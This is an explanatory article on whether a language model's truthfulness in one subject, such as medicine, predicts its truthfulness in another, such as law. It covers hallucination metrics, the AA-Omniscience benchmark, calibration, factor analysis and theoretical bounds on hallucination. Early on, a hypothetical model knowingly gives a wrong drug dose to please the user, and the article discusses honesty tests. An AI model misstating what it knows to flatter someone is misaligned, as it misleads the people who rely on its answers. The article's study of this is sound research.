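# Whether truthfulness measured in one domain predicts truthfulness in other domains

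## What would it mean for truthfulness in one domain to predict truthfulness in another?

A large language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to produce new text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. People ask them about law, medicine, history and almost everything else, and some of the answers are false. Researchers estimate how often answers are false by using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. No benchmark covers every subject, so people use results from one field as evidence about others.

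*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposed that special bodies certify models. A body that certifies a model vouches for many answers that nobody has checked. A hospital that buys a model based on a general score also relies on unchecked answers, and its patients could be harmed if the score does not predict truthfulness in medicine.

### Truthfulness and the measures around it

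Evans and colleagues call a system truthful if it mostly avoids stating falsehoods, and honest if it asserts nothing that it does not believe. A model that learned a wrong drug dose from its training text and repeats it is honest but untruthful. If it has learned the right dose but gives the wrong one to please the user, it is neither. Whether a program can have beliefs is disputed. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) avoid this dispute by defining a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a falsehood.

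Truthfulness is the easier of the two to test, since the tester needs only an answer key. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a benchmark of 6,000 questions that models must answer from memory, under an instruction that admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong. A grading model then marks each answer as correct (*c*), partly correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) or not attempted (*a*). The last of these is abstention: the model declines to answer or says that it does not know. Two measures follow from the counts:

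$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{c}{c+p+i+a}\qquad\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets fully right. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers falsely.

Take an invented model and 100 medical questions. It answers 50 correctly, 5 partly correctly and 15 wrongly, and it abstains on 30. Now forbid the same model to abstain, and suppose that its 30 guesses yield 5 right answers and 25 wrong ones. Its medical knowledge has not changed, but the scores have:

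| | May abstain | Must guess | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct / partly / wrong / abstained | 50 / 5 / 15 / 30 | 55 / 5 / 40 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 / 100 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Hallucination rate | 30% | 89% | 0% |
| False answers per 100 questions | 15 | 40 | 0 |

Guessing improved accuracy but nearly tripled the number of falsehoods. The right-hand column shows the degenerate case that Evans and colleagues concede, in which a system that says nothing is perfectly truthful and perfectly honest. Reports of truthfulness should therefore also give accuracy.

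The hallucination rate can also mislead. A model with 95 right answers, 4 wrong ones and 1 abstention has a rate of 80%, far worse than the 30% in the table, although the model with the 30% rate gives 15 wrong answers. Real models also rank differently on accuracy and hallucination rate. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current edition of the same benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, while Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

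The four counts don't measure honesty. All 15 wrong answers could be sincere mistakes, or the model could represent the right answer in ten of those cases and state something else. Ren and colleagues complain that many tests presented as honesty tests measure only whether the model has its facts right.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence, or verbalized confidence, matches how often it is right. Suppose the invented model attached "95% sure" to 40 of its 70 medical answers, of which 34 were correct (85%), and "70% sure" to the other 30, of which 16 were correct (53%). Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, weighted by the number of answers in each group. Here the gaps are 10 and 17 points, and the ECE is about 0.13. AUROC is the chance that a randomly picked correct answer has a higher stated confidence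 than a randomly picked incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect separation gives 1.0, and this model scores 0.69. If the model had said "85%" and "53%" instead, its ECE would have been almost zero, but its AUROC would still be 0.69 because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. A model can therefore be well calibrated and still be poor at distinguishing its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

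Publications use these terms differently, so comparing their figures can mislead. Jackson and colleagues use "calibration" to mean knowing when to abstain, with no stated probabilities involved. Ren and colleagues use "accuracy" to mean the match between a model's belief and the truth. "Hallucination rate" is the most misleading term. Some benchmarks count a claim as a hallucination if it contradicts the text in the prompt or the training data, whether or not the claim is true. Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis also runs, checks finished legal work against the task's source documents. A 10% rate on a test like that and a 10% rate on AA-Omniscience measure largely different things.

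### Changing the subject, changing the task

A domain is the subject area of a question, such as law or medicine. A task type is the form of the work, such as answering from memory or summarising a given document. AA-Omniscience has recall questions in six domains, so comparing a model's law score with its health score changes the domain and keeps the task type. The law questions in AA-Omniscience and the legal assignments in Harvey LAB-AA share a domain but differ in task type. A tester who goes from medical recall to legal drafting changes both, and if the model does badly on the drafting, the tester cannot tell from that result alone which change was responsible.

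Even within one task type, questions from a new domain usually differ in more than subject. They may also be harder, more recent or more obscure. A change of domain is one form of distribution shift, the general term for any difference between the questions in a test and those a model is given in use.

The format of the prompt can also change which model scores higher. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) gave a set of small models the same 2,365 multiple-choice questions, once with no worked examples in the prompt and once with two. Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points without examples but trailed it by 16.6 with two. The reversal came largely from the layout's effect on Llama, whose drop disappeared when the researchers supplied the examples as earlier turns of a chat. If the medical test had used one format and the legal test the other, the reversal would have looked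 like a difference between medicine and law.

### Level, rank and shared cause

"Predict" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

Level prediction is the most demanding in practice. It means inferring a model's error rate in law, for example, from its error rate in medicine. Rank prediction is more modest, and concerns only which of several models will do better in law. Suppose three models score 90%, 80% and 70% in medicine and 45%, 35% and 25% in law. Rank prediction is perfect because the order is the same, and even the gaps between the models are unchanged, but the best model's error rate has risen from 10% to 55%. The medicine scores are enough to choose among the three models for legal work, but they would badly mislead someone deciding whether any of them is fit for that work.

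The order of models can also reverse while their scores barely change, as when three models score 81, 80 and 79 in one domain and 79, 80 and 81 in another. With models this close, though, the order hardly matters to a buyer.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a benchmark score supports a claim about further questions from the same source if there are enough questions and they are independent of the model and of each other. Applying the score to a different benchmark, which they call extrapolation, needs separate evidence that performance is stable across the change. Their main case is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. When researchers rebuilt its test set by the original procedure, image classifiers scored about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking held. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims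 about rank much better than claims about absolute error. *Benchmark Transparency* (2024) similarly found that the choice of test data affects absolute performance more than rankings. Neither work is about truthfulness, so they give a reason to expect the same pattern there but don't show that it holds.

The third possible meaning is that a single mechanism inside the model causes its truthfulness in both domains. If one disposition to hold back doubtful statements worked in every domain, a developer who strengthened it with medical examples would improve the legal answers too. A correlation between scores doesn't guarantee this. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, takes the distinction between correlation and mechanism from a century of argument over human intelligence, where a general factor can be a statistical summary of test scores or a mechanism that produces them.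 He notes that the correlation among language models could also come from overlapping training text, or just from later models being better at everything.

A shared cause can also exist without producing a correlation across models. If every model had the same disposition to the same degree, the differences between models would come entirely from other things, and comparing models would not reveal the disposition. This is one reason to look inside individual models. Some researchers do this with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity to separate true statements from false ones.

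### Reading a correlation across models

Most evidence on rank prediction is a correlation across models. Each model is a point on a chart, with its score in one domain on the horizontal axis and its score in another on the vertical axis. The correlation is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, 0 when there is no linear trend and −1 when they lie on a falling straight line. A rank correlation uses the models' positions in the order instead of their scores. The three models above have a correlation of 1 on either version, but a correlation gives no information about the level of their scores.

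Noise in the tests pulls the figure down. The reliability of a test is the share of the spread in its scores that reflects real differences between the models, as opposed to accidents such as which questions happened to be in it. If two tests have reliabilities $\rho_X$ and $\rho_Y$, and their errors are independent, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_X\,\rho_Y}$$

Unreliable tests lower the observed correlation between two domains, an effect statisticians call attenuation. If the true correlation between legal and medical truthfulness is 0.9 and the two tests have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, the observed correlation is 0.9 × √(0.7 × 0.6), or about 0.58. A reader who sees only the 0.58 may underestimate how closely the two are related.

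In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction for measurement error that divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. The result can be badly wrong when the reliabilities are themselves poorly estimated. Li and Ni applied the correction to two measures of how hard a picture is to classify, and in 70 of 100 picture classes the corrected correlation was above 1 or below -1, which is impossible. Improving the measurements is safer. For example, averaging two independent measurements that each have a reliability of 0.6 gives a measurement with a reliability of 0.75.

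Errors that the two tests share, such as those from a common grader, can instead inflate the correlation. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that a model acting as judge overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, particularly those from its own developer. If one judge grades both the medical and the legal test, it may inflate the same models' scores on both.

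The range of models in the sample matters as much as the noise. Suppose a model's legal score equals its medical score plus a law-specific deviation with a standard deviation of 5 points. Among models whose medical scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the correlation between the two scores is 15/√(15² + 5²), or 0.95. Among close competitors with a standard deviation of 3 points, it is 3/√(3² + 5²), or 0.51, even though the link between the subjects is the same. Epoch AI, a research group, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks of many kinds, but warns that models released years apart come out in the same order on almost any test, while recent ones may not. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) found that pairs of benchmarks often agree over a wide range of models and disagree about the top few. Buyers usually choose among the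 top few, so the correlation among close competitors is the relevant one for them.

The number of models also matters. Perlitz and colleagues advise using at least ten. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard error of a rank correlation from 15 models as about 0.27 when the true value is near zero, so 15 models can distinguish strong agreement from none, but little more. That figure assumes 15 independent models, which nobody has, because developers release models in families that share training data and design. Models in the same family resemble each other more than models from different families do.

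*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, applies survey statisticians' formula for such clustering to language models. If observations come in clusters of size *n*, with a correlation ρ within each cluster, the variance of their average is 1 + ρ(*n* − 1) times what it would be if they were independent. This factor is called the design effect. For twenty models in four families of five, with ρ = 0.6, the design effect is 3.4, so the twenty models give about as much information as six independent ones. The formula is only a rough guide for a correlation, but with six independent models the correlation's standard error would be near 0.45.

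Measurements on real models suggest that they are far from independent. *Hidden Clones* (2026) examined 17 models that answer questions about images. The correlation between two models' records of right and wrong answers averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families, and by one calculation the 17 models carried the information of fewer than three independent voters. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models were equivalent to about 1.6 independent voters. Both figures describe votes on single items, so they can't be used directly as the sample size for a correlation between domains. They still suggest that keeping one model per developer would not make the sample independent. Kim and colleagues also report that more accurate models tend to make the same mistakes even when they come from different companies.

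It is less clear how much near-copies distort the correlation itself. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from a public repository, many of them near-copies, and removed similar models until 591 remained. The results hardly differed from those in their larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415. Near-copies may barely change the estimate and mainly make it look far more precise than it is.

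## Do models that do well in one subject do well in others?

Models that know more facts in one subject usually know more in others. It is much less clear whether a model that rarely guesses in one subject also rarely guesses in others. The number of false answers a model gives depends on how much it doesn't know and how often it guesses when it doesn't know, and AA-Omniscience measures both.

### How AA-Omniscience works

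Jackson and colleagues released the first edition in November 2025. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and other recognised sources, then rewrote or dropped the ambiguous ones. For example, a draft question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law had many correct answers, so the agent added the court and the year. The answers are short facts, such as a name, date or number.

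The designers also tried the questions on models from many companies and used the results to keep the set difficult. A score of 39% is therefore accuracy on deliberately hard questions, and the same model would presumably do much better on the questions people usually ask. Jackson and colleagues warn that even their division of models into more and less reliable may not hold for easier or harder questions.

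Models answer without web search or other tools. The prompt names the topic, asks for the answer alone and encourages abstention. In the first edition, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers because its grades agreed with human grades more closely than those of three other models did. The grading is strict, so "1.5" is wrong if the right software version is "1.5.0". A response that admits ignorance and then offers two names, one of them right, counts as an abstention.

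The overall score, or index, gives one point for a correct answer, takes one away for an incorrect answer and ignores abstentions and partly correct answers. With accuracy *A* and hallucination rate *H*, it is

$$\text{index}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}=100\,[A-H(1-A)]$$

A model with probability *q* of being right gains 2*q* − 1 points on average by answering, so answering raises its expected score only if *q* is above one half. The size of the penalty is a choice. Jackson and colleagues consider deducting only half a point for a wrong answer in a future edition, which would lower the threshold to one third and favour models that guess more.

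A model that abstained on every question would score 0. In November 2025, that would have ranked it fourth among 36 models, since only three scored above zero. The model that abstained most often still attempted 42% of the questions.

### The scores from 2025 to 2026

The table shows four models from the first results and two from the current edition, v1.1. Artificial Analysis doesn't highlight every figure for every model, so some entries are calculated from the other figures using the formula above. Those entries could be off by a few points because of rounding.

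| Model | Edition | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | v1 | 39% | 81% | 49 | −10 |
| Grok 4 | v1 | 39% | 64% | 39 | 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | v1 | 36% | 48% | 31 | 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | v1 | 16% | 26% | 22 | −6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | 69% | 22 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59% | 11% | 5 | 54 |

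Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, gave less than half as many correct answers as GPT-5, but also less than half as many wrong ones. Similarly, among the 2026 models, Claude Fable 5.1 gave more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also about four times as many wrong ones.

On the original 6,000 questions, the highest index score rose from 4.8 at launch to 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Jackson and colleagues' later leader, and then to 44 for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis moved to v1.1 in October 2026. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new edition has 3,000 questions and a new grader, GPT-5.6 Luna. It leaves out questions that had become too easy and the 600 that the company had published. Most models score lower on v1.1, so scores from the two editions aren't comparable. Gemini 4 Carbon leads v1.1 with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable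 5.1 with 46.

Artificial Analysis published a new sample of questions with v1.1. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average. Changing the questions evidently has little effect on scores if the mix of subjects stays the same. This agreement may be partly by design, though, because for the first edition Jackson and colleagues picked public questions on which models scored about the same as on the full set.

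### Evidence from the six domains

In November 2025, no model led in every subject. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues conclude that buyers should choose a model by its results in their own field.

In the same results, the three models that led the six domains were also the top three of 36 overall. A buyer who knew only the overall ranking could have narrowed the search for the best model in any domain to those three, but couldn't have told which of them to pick. Further down, overall rank was sometimes a poor guide to rank in a single domain. Grok 4 Fast, for example, came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

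Chance accounts for some of the changes in the top models' ranking from one domain to another. If a domain has about 1,000 questions, the choice of questions alone gives an index a standard error of up to about 3 points, and the top three models were within 5 points of each other overall. Part of that error affects all models alike because they answer the same questions, but a small lead in one domain is still weak evidence of a real difference.

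The published figures are not enough to calculate a rank correlation between all the models' scores in two domains, such as law and health. Artificial Analysis presents the results on a colour scale that runs from the worst model in each domain to the best, which hides how far apart the models are and whether a domain is hard for all of them. The scale shows only the index, which combines how much a model knows with how often it guesses.

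Because of this mixing, the domain leaders can't show whether a model guesses more in some subjects than in others. In an invented example, model X guesses on 80% of the questions it can't answer and model Y on 40%, in every subject. In law, X gets 45% right and Y gets 40%, so their indices are 45 − 0.8 × 55 = 1 and 40 − 0.4 × 60 = 16. In health, X gets 60% right and Y again gets 40%, so X scores 60 − 0.8 × 40 = 28 against Y's 16. X overtakes Y only because it gets more questions right in health than in law. Separating guessing from knowledge would require the four counts (correct, partly correct, incorrect and not attempted) for each model in each domain. Until someone publishes them, AA-Omniscience shows that models differ greatly in how much they guess overall, but not whether those differences hold from subject to subject.

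There is some evidence that how often a model invents references depends on the field. *GhostCite* (2026) measured how often models hallucinate citations in different fields of computer science. DeepSeek had the lowest rate overall, but its rate ranged from 2.6% in computer vision to 52.5% in a catch-all category for other computer science. The average across models ranged from 29% in computation and language to 80% in digital libraries. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) also found differences across more distant fields, from 27% in language processing and AI to 50% in structural engineering. The field mattered more than how the request was framed.

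Testing DeepSeek only on computer vision would therefore have suggested that about one in 40 of its references was bad, but in the catch-all category the rate was one in two. Overall rank was a better guide in at least one case. DeepSeek, the best model overall, was also far ahead in hardware architecture, where its rate was 8.6% and Grok 4's was 99.2%. A made-up reference reflects both missing knowledge and a willingness to guess, so these audits can't separate the two either.

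### What factor analysis finds in tests of capability

Capability benchmarks provide actual correlations. They include tests of academic knowledge, mathematics and programming, and researchers have studied them with factor analysis. This is a statistical method that tries to explain the correlations among many tests by a small number of unobserved quantities, called factors. In the simplest version there is one factor:

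$$x_j=\lambda_j f+e_j$$

Here $x_j$ is a model's score on test *j*, $f$ is the model's standing on the factor, and $e_j$ is everything specific to that test, including noise. The loading $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the test is related to the factor. If the scores and the factor are standardized and the $e_j$ are unrelated to each other and to the factor, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 for medicine, 0.8 for law and 0.5 for music would give correlations of 0.72 between medicine and law, 0.45 between medicine and music, and 0.40 between law and music. Researchers estimate the loadings from the correlations, and add a second factor if medicine and law correlate more strongly than one factor can explain.

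Principal component analysis is a close relative. It finds the weighted sum of the tests that captures the largest possible share of the variance in the scores. For *K* tests that all correlate with each other at *r*, which is zero or more, the share is

$$\frac{1+(K-1)\,r}{K}$$

If every pair of four tests has a correlation of 0.9, the first principal component explains 92.5% of the variance in standardized scores. It would still explain 25% if the tests were unrelated, so the share of variance means little without the number of tests.

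Kearns (2025) recounts the early studies in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. In 2023 Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 34 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56. They described three factors, language modelling, reasoning and comprehension, but their statistical model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards of social science. Ilić and Gignac looked for separate abilities in 591 models, like those in theories of human intelligence, but a statistical model with those abilities didn't fit. A general factor common to every test accounted for 66% of the variance, and a second factor combined reading and writing with subject knowledge.

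In 2024, Ruan and colleagues reduced the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks to three components, the first of which explained about 80% of the variance. They then used the results of weaker models to predict how stronger ones would do on complex tasks outside those benchmarks. This is better evidence than a correlation alone because the predictions could have failed.

The pattern holds in larger and more recent samples. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks, using data from Artificial Analysis. One factor explained 75% of the variance, and every loading was above 0.76. Multiplying two benchmarks' loadings gives their expected correlation, so any two of the ten should correlate at about 0.58 or higher.

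Krakauer studied how the pattern changes over time. Across eight benchmarks all 28 correlations were positive, with an average of 0.82. He then divided the models by release date and applied principal component analysis to four benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming:

| Release period | Models | Average correlation | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
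| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period begins with models that reason at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that these models improved at problems needing a long search, such as competition mathematics, without a matching gain in recall. If so, one skill would be a less reliable predictor of another. In this period, the correlation between a harder test of general knowledge and a programming test was only 0.04. But four models are far too few to establish the pattern, as Krakauer acknowledges. Correlations also weaken when scores are near a test's maximum, as recent models' scores are on some of these benchmarks.

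Kearns makes a different objection. Larger models do better on almost everything, so the general factor may be little more than a measure of size. Suppose medical and legal scores each have a correlation of 0.9 with the logarithm of model size, and 0.85 with each other. Among models of equal size, the correlation between the subjects would be

$$\frac{0.85-0.9\times0.9}{1-0.9^2}\approx0.21$$

A buyer comparing models of similar size would learn little about their legal performance from their medical scores. Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences a set of abilities, and those abilities, plus measurement error, determine the scores. The dominant general factor disappeared in this statistical model, which predicted results on unseen tests more accurately than Ruan and colleagues' method.

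It is unclear how strong this objection is. In Burnell and colleagues' data, the factor that explained the most variance had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. In Ilić and Gignac's much larger sample, size explained only 25% of the variance in the general factor. The models must therefore differ in something besides size, perhaps better data or newer training methods, that may well raise scores in many subjects at once.

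These studies support the claim that knowledge carries over between subjects, at least across a wide range of models. They don't measure how strongly it does, because their tests differ in task type as well as subject. Tests of medical and legal recall should be more alike than tests of mathematics and programming, because both involve the same task, so the correlation between subjects may be higher than these studies suggest.

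### Why a general factor of capability is not one of truthfulness

Even if one factor explains most differences in capability, it doesn't follow that a capable model is truthful in every domain. The benchmarks in Krakauer's analysis count correct answers and give no credit for abstaining, so their common factor describes what models can do. The share of questions that a model answers falsely is *H*(1 − *A*), and a factor built from accuracy does not directly measure *H*.

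Jackson and colleagues compared their index, AA-Omniscience, with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average over ten benchmarks of general capability. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on general capability but poorly on AA-Omniscience, because they guessed so often. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, showed the reverse. The comparison was fair because the Intelligence Index did not yet include AA-Omniscience. It now does, with a weight of 10% for accuracy and 5% for not hallucinating, so a correlation between the two today would be partly due to this overlap.

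Jackson and colleagues also found that, among models with published weights, larger ones were clearly more accurate but did not consistently hallucinate less. If the general factor is largely size, as Kearns argues, this is a strong reason not to expect that factor to predict guessing. Shortly before the change of edition, MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate in Jackson and colleagues' results, at 1%. When it didn't answer correctly, it almost always abstained or gave a partly correct answer.

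Guessing can also change while knowledge stays the same. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had accuracies of 56% and 55%, but their hallucination rates were 91% and 50%, so wrong answers fell from 40 to 22 per 100 questions. Hallucination rates can also differ between settings of the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a hallucination rate of 66% without extended reasoning and 46% with reasoning at maximum effort, while its accuracy rose by only two points. Kimi K2.5's hallucination rate rose from 48% to 65% when reasoning was turned on.

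In early 2026, Jackson and colleagues published scores for more than 200 models and settings, which allow a rough calculation. The table below includes only the most accurate entry from each of 18 developers, to avoid counting near-copies from the same family. It ranks accuracy from highest to lowest and hallucination rate from lowest to highest, using unrounded scores.

| Model | Accuracy | Rank | Hallucination rate | Rank |
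|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56% | 1 | 91% | 16 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 52% | 2 | 87% | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 3 | 61% | 1 |
| Grok 4 | 41% | 4 | 64% | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 34% | 5 | 65% | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 33% | 6 | 82% | 6 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 31% | 7 | 89% | 12 |
| GLM-4.7 | 29% | 8 | 90% | 15 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 26% | 9 | 89% | 14 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 25% | 10 | 91% | 17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24% | 11 | 87% | 10 |
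| Mistral Large 3 | 24% | 12 | 84% | 7 |
| Nova 2.0 Pro Preview | 22% | 13 | 87% | 9 |
| Llama Nemotron Ultra | 20% | 14 | 82% | 5 |
| K2-V2 | 18% | 15 | 92% | 18 |
| KAT-Coder-Pro V1 | 17% | 16 | 67% | 4 |
| Mi:dm K 2.5 Pro | 17% | 17 | 89% | 11 |
| K-EXAONE | 16% | 18 | 89% | 13 |

The squared differences between the two ranks add up to 758, so the rank correlation is

$$1-\frac{6\times758}{18\times(18^2-1)}\approx0.22$$

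More accurate models guessed slightly less, but with 18 models the standard error is about 0.24 when the true correlation is zero, so the result is compatible with no relation. It also depends heavily on which models are included. Replacing Gemini 3 Pro Preview with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which is less than one point lower in accuracy, raises the correlation to 0.49. Accuracy is too weak a guide to how often a model guesses, so testers have to measure guessing directly.

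## Why does one model make more errors in some subjects than in others?

A model makes more errors in some subjects mainly because its training text covers them less thoroughly. Its error rates also differ between subjects because of how recent the facts are, how exact the answers must be and which language people ask in. Model size and a habit of guessing affect every subject, so they tend to raise or lower all of a model's error rates together. They can still widen the gap between two subjects, because guessing adds the most errors in subjects the model knows least about.

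### Rare facts

Most of the people, places and other things in a training text appear in it only a few times. *LMEnt* (2025), a research suite for tracing what models learn from their training text, gives counts for about 4.3 million such entities in a corpus of 3.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words). About 23% of them appear once, and 74% appear ten times or fewer. Only 0.3% appear more than 1,000 times.

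Models are more accurate about entities that appear more often in their training text. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this on Pythia-12B and other models whose training text is public, so the mentions of each entity can be counted. In every model tested, accuracy correlated positively with the logarithm of that count.

Most commercial developers keep their training text secret, so researchers need a stand-in for how often something appears in it. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, used citation counts, because highly cited papers appear more often on the web. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of twenty topics and checked all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were entirely correct, 68 matched real papers but had some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper.

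All twenty topics came from computer science, and with five references per topic, the difference between any two topics could easily be chance. The evidence for a link with citation counts is stronger. Among 81 references to real papers, the logarithm of the citation count had a correlation of 0.75 with how closely the reference matched the true record. GPT-4.1 reproduced the records of papers with more than roughly 1,200 citations almost word for word. The correlation excludes invented references, though, because they have no citation counts.

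How often facts appear in the training data affects error rates within subjects as well as between them. A landmark Supreme Court judgment appears in textbooks and newspapers, while a county court ruling may appear online once. A test made up of landmark cases would therefore overstate how reliable a practising lawyer would find the model.

### From generating to classifying

The rarity of a fact explains why a model doesn't know it, but not why the model makes up an answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a two-part explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The first part concerns pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text.

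Suppose that the training text contains no falsehoods at all. Let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible but false ones. Now imagine a quiz in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the kind of text the model learns from, and half are random members of *E*. The task is to say which items are valid. Any language model can take this quiz, because it assigns a probability to every statement. It labels a statement valid if that probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

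$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{quiz}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err<sub>quiz</sub> is the share of quiz items that it mislabels. If it mislabels 10% of the items and the last two terms are negligible, at least 20% of its output is false.

The proof considers the two ways of mislabelling an item:

- **Accepting a false statement.** Each false statement makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the quiz. If the model accepts it, the model also generates it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, which is more than twice as much.
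- **Rejecting a valid statement.** This happens when the model gives the statement a low probability. A calibrated model generates low-probability statements, taken together, as often as they occur in the source of its training text. Valid statements can account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of that output, so the rest must be false.

Calibration here concerns the probabilities a model assigns to whole texts, not the confidence it states in words. The term δ measures how far the model departs from calibration at the 1/|*E*| threshold. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

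### Facts that appear only once

Models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns they can learn. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has never seen a person's birthday can only guess. The proportion of people whose birthdays a model has never seen is hard to observe directly but possible to estimate.

A model's training text might contain ten statements about birthdays: five about Einstein, three about Marie Curie and one each about two little-known people. Two of the ten concern someone who appears only once, so the singleton rate is 20%. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this rate to estimate the chance that the next statement will be about someone new. A model that imitates the source of the text will give birthdays for unfamiliar people about 20% of the time, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. Its error rate should therefore be about 20% or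 more, even if it has memorized every birthday in its training text.

The full bound subtracts some corrections. With *N* training statements, a singleton rate sr and at least *m* wrong answers to every question, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;\text{sr}-\frac{2}{m}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

For 100 million statements about birthdays, a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the formula gives an error rate of at least 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18%. The guaranteed minimum falls to about 8% with one million statements. With 10,000, the result is negative, so the formula doesn't guarantee any errors.

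In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala published an earlier form of the bound and suggested that it could explain why models hallucinate some types of fact more than others. Capital cities appear repeatedly, so their singleton rate is close to zero, while many birthdays appear in only one obituary. The singleton rate is a share of statements, not of entities. In the *LMEnt* corpus, 23% of entities appear once, but they account for less than 3% of mentions.

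### What the bound assumes, and the replies

The bound assumes that the facts are random and independent, that the training text is free of errors, that each answer can take only one form, and that users' questions resemble the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that errors in the training text or several ways of stating a fact would only make hallucination more common. The bound also assumes that the model is calibrated, and a model that isn't can avoid it. They point out that a program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. The bound therefore applies to models that have only been pretrained and not necessarily to chatbots, which go through further training.

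Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that in Kalai and Vempala's framework, a model that produces statements from outside its training text will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data alone won't prevent this. Their proof, like Kalai and Vempala's, assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model can work out a sum it has never seen, so the bound is of little use for predicting error rates in mathematics.

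The theory has more trouble explaining errors in references to publications. Publications appear on personal web pages, in CVs and in other papers, so few should be singletons, yet models often invent references. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, acknowledges this and suggests that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. These errors don't contradict the bound, which is only a minimum, but they mean that a subject with few singletons can still have a high error rate.

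### Recent facts and exact answers

A model's training text doesn't cover events after its cutoff date, which for GPT-4.1 is June 2024. Facts from shortly before the cutoff also appear less often, because people have had less time to write about them. When a rule or a software version changes, there may be more training text about the old one than the new one for years. This should make models err more often in tax law and software than in ancient history, and Niimi did find lower scores for newer research topics.

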